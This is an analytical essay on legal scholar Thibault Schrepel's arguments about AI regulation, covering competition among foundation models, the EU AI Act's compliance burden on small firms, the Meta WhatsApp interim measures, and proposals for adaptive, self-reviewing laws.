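# Thibault Schrepel on AI regulation: the case against fixed rules and for adaptive ones

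## 2023: Competition enforcement first, and no forced licensing

Thibault Schrepel is a legal scholar who studies competition in digital markets and how law copes with fast-changing technology. Schrepel is an associate professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford University's center for law and computing, and has been an adjunct professor at Cornell Tech in New York since January 2026. At Stanford, Schrepel founded Computational Antitrust, a project on computational tools for competition authorities. More than 80 agencies take part, according to VU Amsterdam's *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM*.

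Schrepel argues that lawmakers who write detailed rules while a technology is still changing will often get them wrong, and that the cost of complying falls hardest on small firms. Schrepel's own proposals for regulating AI include new legal duties for the largest developers and tougher action against firms that shut out rivals.

The argument uses two legal terms throughout. An *ex ante* rule imposes a duty before anyone has shown harm, as when a city inspects a restaurant's kitchen before letting it open. *Ex post* enforcement acts against particular conduct after it occurs, as when the city fines the restaurant after its guests fall ill. Licenses and compulsory risk assessments are ex ante rules. Most competition cases are ex post, since an authority examines what a firm has done, then orders it to stop or fines it.

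Schrepel takes his economics from W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer long associated with the Santa Fe Institute. "I am Arthurian myself," he wrote in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions* (2024). Arthur is best known for his work on increasing returns, processes in which success brings further advantage. A navigation app that learns about traffic from its drivers' phones, for example, gives better directions as more drivers use it, which attracts still more drivers. In such a market, a small early accident can decide which product wins, even if it isn't the best one. Schrepel's example of such an accident, in *Toward A Working Theory of Ecosystems in Antitrust Law* (2024), is Taylor Swift promoting an AI app.

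Arthur's field, complexity science, also studies emergence, the appearance of system-wide behavior that nobody can fully deduce from the parts. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver brakes only to keep a safe distance, but together they bring traffic to a halt. Schrepel applies this idea to law, where firms adapt to a new rule and their adaptations change the market in ways the legislator could not have predicted from the rule's text. In *Complexity Science for Antitrust Lawyers*, Schrepel described the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes standing duties on the largest platforms, as a law that cannot adapt to its own effects. With Nicolas Petit of the European University Institute, Schrepel also warned in 2023 that traditional competition law was "doomed to irrelevance" unless it took account of complexity, in which they included feedback loops and increasing returns.

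### How an early lead could last

Schrepel applied these ideas to AI in June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He wrote *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* with Alex "Sandy" Pentland, then a professor at MIT. Foundation models are large AI models that people can put to many uses. Schrepel and Pentland (2023) objected to treating them all alike, because the forces that favor the leader differ from one kind of model to another. A journal version appeared in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in 2025.

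They sorted the models by who has access to them:

| Type of model | Who can use it | Increasing returns | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Any internet user, as with ChatGPT | Significant | The ten-millionth user improves the model less than the first |
| Ecosystem | A defined group, such as the firms in one industry | Moderate | A model tuned for one industry transfers poorly to another |
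| Personal | One person, company or government | Small | Tuning for one user does little for the next |

The borders are loose. Schrepel and Pentland used BloombergGPT, a finance model, to illustrate both the general public type and the personal one.

A general chatbot that starts slightly ahead of its rivals can extend its lead. The developer uses what people type into it to train the model further, and the better model attracts more users, who bring in revenue. The developer can spend that revenue on advertising and on data that smaller rivals cannot afford; Reddit, Stack Overflow and Twitter had all begun charging for access by mid-2023. A big audience also makes the model an attractive partner for products that already reach the public. All of this brings in more users, and the cycle repeats. A company like Google can start with a large audience by adding a model to services that billions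 of people already use. Schrepel and Pentland wrote that firms in this position compete more *for* the market than *in* it.

The cycle slows because each additional user improves the model less, so a smaller rival can eventually reach much the same quality. Schrepel and Pentland inferred that the leader may still keep its position once its model is no longer better, since developers have built on it and users are slow to switch. They expected the larger general public developers to gain dominance this way, though they allowed for "a multiplicity of possible outcomes". They expected competition to stay intense for personal models.

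They also discussed the opposing forces at some length. Microsoft researchers had introduced low-rank adaptation in 2021, which makes customizing a model far cheaper by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They judged that a fairly small model, built by a Berkeley laboratory on top of Meta's LLaMA, competed with ChatGPT because it had learned from better data. They did not reach a conclusion on whether the cost of training would concentrate the market. They also did not measure how much users' inputs improve a model, but deduced the feedback loop from Arthur's theory.

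### "Innovation first"

If early advantages can harden into dominance, a rule that slows down small developers does lasting damage. Schrepel and Pentland therefore proposed an "innovation first" principle, under which "policymakers and enforcers should only restrict innovation to address existing and documented risks". They wanted lawmakers to "reject precautionary approaches", which restrict a technology because of harms nobody has yet observed, and to protect innovation as a fundamental objective "that can only be trumped by fundamental rights". They added that they were not opposing all restrictions on innovation.

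They support the principle mostly on the grounds of economic growth, citing an OECD estimate that innovation often accounts for at least half of it. That is a good reason to value innovation, but it doesn't settle whether waiting for documented harm does less harm overall than precaution. Waiting could be worse when the potential harm is very large and irreversible, and advocates of licensing start from this concern.

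Under this principle, legislators should publish an assessment of whether a new rule would lead to monopoly power before they enact it. The field should also stay "as permissionless as possible": unless strictly necessary, rules should not force licensing, put up barriers to data, or raise the cost of compliance above what small and medium-sized firms can afford. The famous objection to licensing is only a brief item in this list. Schrepel and Pentland did not say what would count as strictly necessary, or distinguish a license to build a model from a license to use someone's data. They were suspicious of the first calls for regulation because these had come from big developers, which might like to see higher barriers to entry. One was OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had asked in May 2023 for a US or global agency. The suspicion is fair, but a rule that suits a large firm may still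 prevent harm.

Schrepel and Pentland argued that where duties are needed, large firms should carry the heavier ones, and pointed to the size thresholds in the EU's Digital Services Act as a model. They also cited a study of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, in which exposed firms lost 8% of their profits and small companies lost nearly twice the average. They expected the draft AI Act's paperwork to have the same effect. They opposed a single AI regulator, arguing that an industry can capture one body more easily than several. They preferred an informal council of existing agencies, like the one that links Britain's privacy, competition, communications and financial authorities.

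Two of the proposals fit poorly with the rest. Schrepel and Pentland wanted to let open-source and "open access" companies pool research and form alliances without notifying competition authorities or risking cartel penalties. The EU already exempts some research agreements, but only where the partners together hold no more than 25% of the market and at least three comparable research efforts compete with theirs. They would drop both conditions for open companies. Yet they define open access as offering a model through a programming interface while keeping the model private, and their example is OpenAI. Read literally, the exemption would cover OpenAI, the firm best placed to win the feedback race.

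The other proposal is an exception to privacy and data-ownership law for training models, so that small firms don't have to pay for data that large firms can buy. The reasoning about competition is sound, but the protection of personal data is itself a fundamental right in the EU, and the paper allows only fundamental rights to override innovation. It leaves that conflict unresolved.

Schrepel and Pentland told competition authorities to concentrate on general public models, where an illegal advantage would compound, and especially on conduct that cuts rivals off from users. Examples are exclusive contracts, discrimination by a platform, and tying, in which a firm uses one product to keep customers on another. They thought pricing and access to big data deserved less attention. They also wanted the law to impose a fairly demanding ex ante duty on major developers to maintain automated audit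 trails, systems that continuously monitor a model's outputs and raise an alert when these leave a set range.

### A rule that checks its own results

Schrepel's later work developed from another 2023 proposal, for "complex adaptive regulations", which are laws that respond to the effects they create. Lawmakers would choose metrics for the outcome they want and set up tools, called "sensors", to collect them. They would also publish in advance the thresholds at which the rule will become stricter or looser, so that firms know when to expect a change.

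The example is a duty on generative AI to cite its sources, meant to protect copyright holders. Lawmakers would first have to define that protection. If they want people to keep visiting the rights holders' websites, they would set a traffic target and a deadline. They would then monitor the traffic and publish the figures for others to analyze. If traffic falls short at the deadline, they would repeal or strengthen the duty, following principles they announced at the start.

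A shortfall in traffic could be a reason to either repeal the citation duty or strengthen it. If the citations are too easy to overlook, a stricter duty would help. But readers who already have their answer may not click on anything, which would make the duty useless. Traffic may also have dropped for a reason unrelated to the law, such as a change in a search engine's ranking. Distinguishing between these causes requires a comparison, for instance with a country that has no such duty. Schrepel and Pentland came close to this point when they called for documented regulatory experiments in different regions, which would provide counterfactuals, but the fuller design came in 2025 and 2026.

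### The forecast three years on

The prediction of dominance has so far come true only in part. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural network effects*. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This roughly matches the handful of leading firms that Schrepel and Pentland expected.

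However, the followers are closer than a self-reinforcing lead would suggest. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared the best publicly available closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Access to users has also mattered less than the theory implies. Meta can put a model in front of billions of people, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of its Muse Wonder 44 points on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

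These figures measure quality, but the 2023 forecast was that dominance could outlast a lead in quality, so shares of users would be a better test. The other forecast, that ecosystem and personal models would draw investment away from general ones "in the not-too-distant future", had no date, so it is hard to check.

### Meta, WhatsApp and the speed of enforcement

Schrepel has continued to support competition cases. In *A Database of Antitrust Initiatives Targeting Generative AI*, Schrepel, Yerebakan and Baladima (2024) called enforcement "a powerful tool". But enforcement may be too slow. If a market tips while investigators are still collecting documents, a correct decision several years later repairs little. A dispute over WhatsApp gives some evidence on whether enforcement can act in time. It concerns cutting rivals off from users, which is the conduct Schrepel and Pentland had singled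 out.

On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced new terms for businesses that connect their systems to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, the terms would ban general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, leaving only Meta's own. The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It was already examining whether Meta had abused a dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it widened that case in November. It then ordered Meta to suspend the terms, as it announced in *A576* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms* dates the opening of the case to 22 July 2025 and the order to 22 December. The order therefore came 68 days after the new terms appeared and more than three weeks before the ban was due to take effect, but it applied only in Italy.

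The European Commission took longer. It opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission judged equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it does not comply. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

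Almost eight months had passed since the new terms appeared. Rivals had spent nearly five of them either banned or facing the fee, apart from an offer of one free month in May that Morningstar reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Almost eight months is quick for competition law, but it is more than twice the time lag Raschka found between the best closed and the best open-weight models.

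The remedy is nonetheless close to what Schrepel and Pentland recommended in 2023, when they preferred access to users over forced data sharing. It also supports a point Schrepel took from Arthur, that authorities need only interfere a little if they act early but need stronger remedies if they act late. Ribera said the Commission was only asking Meta to go back to what it had been doing until January.

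The WhatsApp case may not generalize far. Interim measures require an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the European Commission had used them only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera conceded that slow action by competition authorities in some past cases might have let dominant firms become entrenched. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission also had an earlier state of affairs to restore. EU law forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and a developer that became dominant through better feedback and more revenue would not have committed an abuse. Ex post enforcement can therefore do little about the loop that Schrepel and Pentland described if firms stay within the law.

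Even the WhatsApp order could still be overturned. Meta called it overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, and its lawyers at Slaughter and May report that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission had already rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them. The main investigation has no legal deadline.

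## 2023–2025: What the EU AI Act does to competition

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two layers. The first regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices and imposes ex ante duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, but hardly regulates others, such as spam filtering. The second regulates general-purpose AI models, the Act's near-equivalent of foundation models, whatever people do with them. Developers must document these models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

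Schrepel circulated a critique of the Act in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating it, and published a revised version in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* in 2025. Network Law Review's *What competition experts should know about the AI Act*, which introduced the draft, offers two reasons for competition lawyers to study the Act: it indirectly gives competition authorities new powers, and it changes how firms compete. Most of Schrepel's critique is about the Act's drawbacks, but he credits it with one clear benefit for competition, since a single European law spares firms from dealing with a different law in each member state.

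### What the documentation costs

Schrepel's main example is Article 11. Anyone who wants to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU must first write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must explain how the firm developed the system, which pre-trained models or outside tools it used, what hardware the system needs and how it connects to other software. The firm must also list the technical standards it applied, formally declare that the system complies, and describe how it will monitor the system after the sale, according to the copy of the Act's Annex IV published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

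Schrepel concludes that a firm needs both technical and legal experts for this documentation. He is clearly right about the technical experts, but his case for legal experts rests partly on a misreading. He writes that the documentation must cover freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, and freedom of art and science, which he places in Articles 11 to 13 of the Act's Section 2. Those rights are in Articles 11 to 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Section 2 of the Act contains the "Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems", as the European Commission's *Article 11* page shows, and the Act's own Articles 11 to 13 deal with documentation, logs and transparency. A small firm would probably still want a lawyer, since Annex IV covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but the legal task is narrower than Schrepel suggests.

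He also notes that nearly 800 Microsoft employees needed a decade to carry out a US court's order to document how Windows computers communicate with servers. That was a far bigger job than describing one AI product, so it is a poor guide to the cost of complying with Article 11.

The argument about small firms doesn't depend on the exact cost. Much of the work is the same whether a firm sells its system to ten customers or ten thousand, so a firm with more sales can spread the cost more thinly. The following figures are illustrative, and assume that documenting one system costs €200,000:

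| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Cost of documenting one system | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the duty applies to each system and a large firm probably sells several. With 40 systems, the large firm would pay €8 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. The small firm would still pay a share of its revenue 25 times as large.

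The final Act lets small and medium-sized firms submit their documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission had not yet created when Schrepel finished his article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this option to somewhat larger companies, with up to 749 employees, and requires the bodies that certify AI systems to accept the form. It still leaves the Commission to draw up the form. A small firm must still cover every element in Annex IV, so the form may save writing time but won't reduce the testing and record-keeping behind it. If the form halved the cost in the example, the small firm would still pay 5% of its revenue.

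Schrepel objects that no other requirement in Section 2 offers small firms such relief. The Act does offer some elsewhere. For example, firms must run a quality-management system but can adapt it to their size.

As in 2023, Schrepel would reserve the strictest duties for the most successful companies, judged here by their number of users. The Commission had argued that every provider must meet the high-risk requirements because they are strictly necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights. Schrepel replies that the Act exempts military AI, so exceptions are possible. But the EU exempts military AI because national security is the responsibility of its member states. That reason has no bearing on whether small firms' products are safe. A start-up's diagnostic software can injure a patient just as a large company's can. User thresholds make more sense for harms that grow with the audience,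 such as the spread of false information.

### Evidence from the GDPR

Nobody could measure the effects of the high-risk duties in 2025, so Schrepel turned to the GDPR again. He reported that it had raised the cost of storing data by about 20%, and that two years later EU firms were storing 26% less data and doing about 15% less computing than their US counterparts. These figures come from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used the records of a large cloud-computing provider.

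For storage, they compared about 16,000 EU firms with about 16,000 US firms, all of which used data centers only on their own side of the Atlantic. They measured how storage changed after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, comparing firms in the same industry with similar earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it more plausible that the law caused the later gap. The gap was 13% in the first year and 26% in the second. These are relative changes, so EU firms may still have stored more data every year, but with slower growth than US firms.

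The 20% increase in the cost of data is a less direct estimate. Demirer and colleagues modeled how firms combine data with computing, and attributed to the GDPR any shift away from data that they could not explain by prices or general trends. In their February 2026 revision, the increase averages 22%, with 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. This difference supports Schrepel's argument better than the averages he quoted. But data is only a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. The increase totals €18 billion a year across the industries they studied.

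The study has a more basic limit as evidence for Schrepel's argument about Article 11, because that argument concerns a largely fixed cost. Demirer and colleagues estimated costs that rise with the amount of data a firm holds, and left out fixed ones such as a data protection officer's salary. They included only firms that were using the provider's cloud well before the GDPR, so they could not tell whether the law kept new firms out. They also excluded multinationals, so they could not tell whether these gained at the expense of smaller rivals. In addition, the GDPR was partly meant to make firms store less personal data. Two other studies that they cite address competition more directly, and both found that the advertising sector became more concentrated after the law took effect.

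The GDPR also applies to many more firms, because almost every company holds personal data about customers or employees, while the AI Act's high-risk duties cover only certain uses of AI. The GDPR evidence therefore makes it credible that compliance will burden small firms more than large ones, but it can't show by how much.

Direct evidence of the Act's effect on competition is still scarce, mainly because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In its 2026 regulation, the EU concedes that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", but blames delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. It also cites data showing that a duty to train staff in AI burdened smaller firms in particular, and has since softened that duty. This is the closest thing so far to official confirmation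 of Schrepel's prediction, though the duty is a minor one.

Other evidence comes from what firms expect. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the industry group's members considered the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) cites several studies and surveys in which uncertainty about the Act made firms hesitate to invest. Such answers are worth taking seriously, but firms facing a new law have a reason to emphasize its costs. In 2024, Wolters Kluwer's *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* warned that the Act might reinforce market consolidation and added that nobody could measure its effects yet, which is still true of the high-risk duties.

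### Vague terms, standards and shared information

Uncertainty also burdens firms, and Schrepel finds a lot of it in the Act's wording. The Commission's first draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be free of errors. That requirement was clear but impossible to meet, because no firm can check trillions of entries by hand. The final Act requires data to be error-free "to the best extent possible". Schrepel prefers the new wording but expects lawsuits over what it means. A firm that gets it wrong risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), likewise argues that uncertainty favors companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

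Schrepel also criticizes the Act for treating predictable and unpredictable systems alike. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. He would apply the strictest duties only to unpredictable systems in high-risk uses, which would lighten the burden on firms that have already reduced the risk through their design. But a deterministic system isn't necessarily safe, since a hiring program that marks down women will do so every time. Developers can also make a chatbot more predictable by having it always choose the most likely next word, but this doesn't make its answers fair or accurate.

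Schrepel's concern about standards is more persuasive. Under the Act, a firm is presumed to comply if it follows the standards of Europe's official standards organizations. Schrepel expects most firms to do this, because proving compliance otherwise costs more and is legally riskier. Whoever writes the standards therefore largely decides what the Act requires in practice, and big companies can more easily spare engineers to sit on the committees that write them. EU law states that small firms are sometimes underrepresented there. In the 2023 draft, Schrepel proposed giving small firms at least a third of the seats when these organizations adopt AI standards, but the EU did not take this up. He offers no evidence that large firms have captured the process. Delay has been the more visible problem so far. According to Raposo, the organizations were still working on the standards in September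 2026.

A more unusual objection is that the Act could help firms exploit their customers and collude with rivals. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, which may show when customers use a system and what decisions they make with it. A provider could use this information against its own customers, as the Commission accused Amazon of doing with data from independent sellers. Rivals with access to one another's logs could use them to align their prices. Schrepel thinks that importers and distributors will need to see logs and training data to check that a system complies. He thinks firms accused of collusion might then argue that they had to share this information for safety.

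This seems overstated. Importers have to check that the provider has completed its assessment and prepared the documentation, which they can do without reading the training data. The danger from a provider's own logs is more realistic, but many software companies can already see how their customers use a product, and competition law applies to what they do with that knowledge.

The Act may make collusion easier to detect. The national authorities that supervise AI products can inspect documentation and training data, and source code if other checks prove insufficient. Every year they must report anything of potential interest to competition authorities, which normally can't demand such information unless they suspect an infringement. Schrepel expects this to lead to more investigations. He also thinks competition authorities in some countries may hesitate to use AI themselves in the cases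 where it would be most useful. The Act classes AI that evaluates evidence of crimes as high-risk, and some countries, including France and Ireland, treat the worst cartels as crimes.

### Sandboxes

The Act's main offer to small firms is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which firms test products under special conditions. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and the model spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. Under the AI Act, each member state must provide at least one, alone or jointly with others. Small firms can join for free, agree on a plan with the authority, and receive guidance while they develop and test their system. If they follow the plan in good faith, the authority cannot fine them. But they remain liable for any harm they cause, and Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for such close scrutiny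 in return for little more than advice.

Schrepel similarly doubts that the many small firms that compete by moving fast will want to collect documented consent from every participant or wait for an authority to approve their tests. He takes both requirements from Articles 60 and 61, which govern real-world tests *outside* sandboxes. His worry about delay is still reasonable inside a sandbox, because a firm has to agree on a plan before it starts, and since July 2026 that plan must include any real-world testing plan that applies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues identify another deterrent, which is firms' fear that a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices.

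There is little experience to test these doubts against. The EU has moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. It has also allowed its AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to open an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller companies priority. Schrepel wrote that empirical studies would have to establish whether sandboxes help innovation, but those studies can't be done until enough firms have taken part.

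### ChatGPT and the draft that did not fit

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had only the layer of rules about uses, under which a system's intended purpose would determine which rules applied to it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose. The same model could help diagnose a disease, which would be a high-risk use, or write a poem, which would not. *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay from early 2023, questioned whether anyone could sort such systems into high-risk and other categories. The EU added the layer for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

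Schrepel uses this episode to argue against "future-proof" regulation, which lawmakers draft broadly in the hope that it will not need revision. Broad wording works as long as new products fit a law's categories. A court can decide, for example, that a rule about vehicles covers electric scooters. But if a law assigns duties by purpose, courts cannot interpret it to determine the duties of a developer whose model has no particular purpose. The EU had to change the Act's design, and Schrepel argues that it could do so only because the Act was not yet law. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he argued more broadly that "emergence defeats prediction", meaning that lawmakers cannot write lasting categories for AI because it develops abilities that nobody can foresee.

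Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the usual story about ChatGPT and the Act incomplete. Uuk doesn't mention Schrepel. He is not a neutral observer, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models. By his account, the institute and others warned in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT, that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member governments, suggested that such AI might need separate treatment. France pursued the idea in 2022, and by late that year the governments had agreed on some duties for providers. The European Parliament proposed a tiered system for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version in December.

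These dates weaken the claim that emergence kept people from predicting the problem. Several people foresaw that models without a fixed purpose would not fit the draft, and governments were working on this before ChatGPT appeared. Governments lacked urgency more than foresight, and Uuk agrees that ChatGPT created that urgency. Schrepel also credits the Parliament with the new rules but omits the Council's earlier work.

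Schrepel's narrower argument about broad wording holds up. Uuk accepts that the original draft had a gap, which negotiators filled by writing new rules. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, found that specific provisions for general-purpose models made the Act more future-proof than technology-neutral wording alone would have. This supports his argument, but it also suggests that lawmakers can make a law last longer by choosing better categories, which is harder to reconcile with his claim that prediction is hopeless.

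Schrepel's point about timing also mostly holds, since the changes up to December 2023 all came before the EU adopted the Act. For the period since then, Uuk points to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft it, and the EU can revise it without amending the Act. The AI Office has more than 125 staff and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who may alert it to new dangers.

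These arrangements let the EU adjust what it expects of developers, although Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. But a code can only detail duties that the Act already contains. If a future kind of AI fitted neither layer, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. They did amend it in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force, so adoption has not made the text as hard to change as Schrepel feared. However, that reform kept both layers, so it does not show whether the EU could replace a category that had failed.

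## 2025–2026: Measuring and designing laws that can change

Schrepel favors adaptive regulation because it lets lawmakers plan for being wrong about what AI will become. The idea develops his 2023 proposal for laws with built-in monitoring and announced thresholds for change. In a 2025 working paper, published as a journal article in 2026, he measured how adaptive recent EU laws already are and proposed a design for future ones.

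### Eight laws, fourteen criteria

Schrepel examined eight laws on the digital economy that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024. Two concern data sharing and two concern online platforms. The other four deal with AI, semiconductors, the cybersecurity of connected products, and the ability of banks and other financial firms to withstand computer failures.

He scored each law on fourteen criteria in four groups. For monitoring, he checked whether authorities must collect data on a law's effects, whether firms must supply it in real time, and whether software can process it. Triggers are events or measured thresholds that oblige an authority to review a rule, and here he checked whether the law defines indicators, sets review dates and makes reviews compulsory. For means of change, he checked which parts of a law the Commission can alter on its own, and whether rules can become looser as well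 as stricter. For institutional learning, he checked who may propose changes and whether authorities must consult outsiders or assess a change's impact before making it.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, which summarizes the study, gives the main counts:

| Feature | Laws that have it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Duty to collect some data on the law's effects | About 75%, or six |
| Real-time monitoring | One, the Digital Services Act, for very large platforms |
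| Machine-readable reporting | Two |
| Defined indicators for reviewing the law | Two, the Chips Act and the AI Act |
| Wording such as "where appropriate" that makes reviews optional | Six |
| Power for anyone except the Commission to start a revision | None |

The EU therefore collects a fair amount of information but rarely commits to acting on it. Under the Chips Act, for example, officials must report every year on venture capital for start-ups and several other indicators, but no one has to reconsider the law, whatever the figures are. The first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products, is not due until 2030.

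The scores measure what the laws' texts contain, not how well the laws work. A law with every feature on the list can still do harm, and lawmakers can revise a law that has none of them. Schrepel did not test whether high-scoring laws get better results, which would be hard with laws this new. Almost any EU law would get the same result in the last row of the table, because the EU treaties let only the Commission propose legislation in nearly all fields. That row is therefore weak evidence of how carefully these eight laws were drafted.

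### Can the Commission loosen the AI Act?

The AI Act scores better than most. The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year and several other parts of the Act every four years, and a board of national representatives can recommend changes to both lists. But *The Future-Proof Fantasy* criticized the Act for often allowing change in only one direction, because Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses but not remove them.

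That is a mistake, because Article 7(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission remove a use by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Schrepel's own 2025 article on the Act and competition cites this power. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 7 unchanged and lists paragraph 3 among the Commission's delegated powers.

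Adding a use is still easier than removing one. To add a use, the Commission must find that it belongs to an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. To remove one, the Commission must find both that it no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Act's eleven criteria for judging risk include how much people benefit from the AI system, but not the cost of compliance. If small firms abandoned a moderately risky use because of the paperwork, it would still have to stay on the list. Schrepel could fairly have made this narrower complaint. Nobody knows yet how the Commission will use the power, since Article 7 applies only from December 2027.

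### Four principles and one number

Schrepel's design is based on four principles. The AI Act's rule for identifying the most capable general-purpose models is a good test of them because it depends on a single number. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

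The number of models above this threshold has grown quickly. Schrepel counted four in April 2024: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Mistral Large and Inflection-2. The research group Epoch AI later identified 33 in a list that stops in mid-2025, so there must be more today. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 46 times the threshold. Part of the increase comes from better counting, since Epoch's list includes GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were already out in April 2024. Many of the computation figures are also rough, because Epoch often inferred them from test scores when developers disclosed too little. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The number is still clearly rising, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

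Schrepel would first have each law state which parts are essential and stable, such as core definitions and the protection of fundamental rights, and leave the changeable technical details to faster procedures. The AI Act already handles its compute threshold this way. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more.

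Authorities would also monitor continuously instead of waiting for periodic reports. Schrepel suggests that providers of high-risk systems maintain a programming interface that lets national authorities see performance and incident rates directly. For the compute threshold, developers might report in a standard format how much computation each model used, how it performed in safety tests and what incidents followed. They would also have to report on some models below the threshold, because if those caused as many serious incidents as the models above it, the threshold would be set at the wrong level.

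To make sure someone acts on the data, Schrepel wants several bodies to be able to start a review. For example, member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one. Other reviews would start automatically when measurements reached certain thresholds, and faster reviews would be possible in emergencies. After each regular review, authorities would have to propose a change or justify keeping the rule.

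A law could, for instance, oblige the Commission to review the compute threshold once 30 models exceeded it, but that wouldn't determine whether to raise or lower it. If many ordinary products now exceed the threshold, it may be too low. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same computation, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today is probably more capable than one trained with as many in 2023, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The 2023 example of a duty to cite sources also left open how the rule should change.

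Finally, authorities would keep a shared public record of each change, including what prompted it, who gave evidence and what officials expected. An expert body for each law would maintain the record, and a European board would compare experience across laws and report every three years. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, authorities could check two years later whether the newly exempt models had caused harm.

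Schrepel thinks such a record matters especially for ex ante rules, because these reduce the case law that authorities learn from. In an ordinary competition case, investigators gather evidence on what a firm did and how it affected the market, and judges correct their errors. The Digital Markets Act bans some conduct in advance, so authorities issue fewer decisions and establish fewer facts. This is a drawback of ex ante rules, though they also produce evidence, such as test results and incident reports. Authorities still issue decisions on breaches, and since the 2026 reform the AI Office must publish those it makes about AI systems. None of this shows what would have happened without the rule. Competition cases give a better idea, but only because the conduct went ahead.

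### Objections to rules that change

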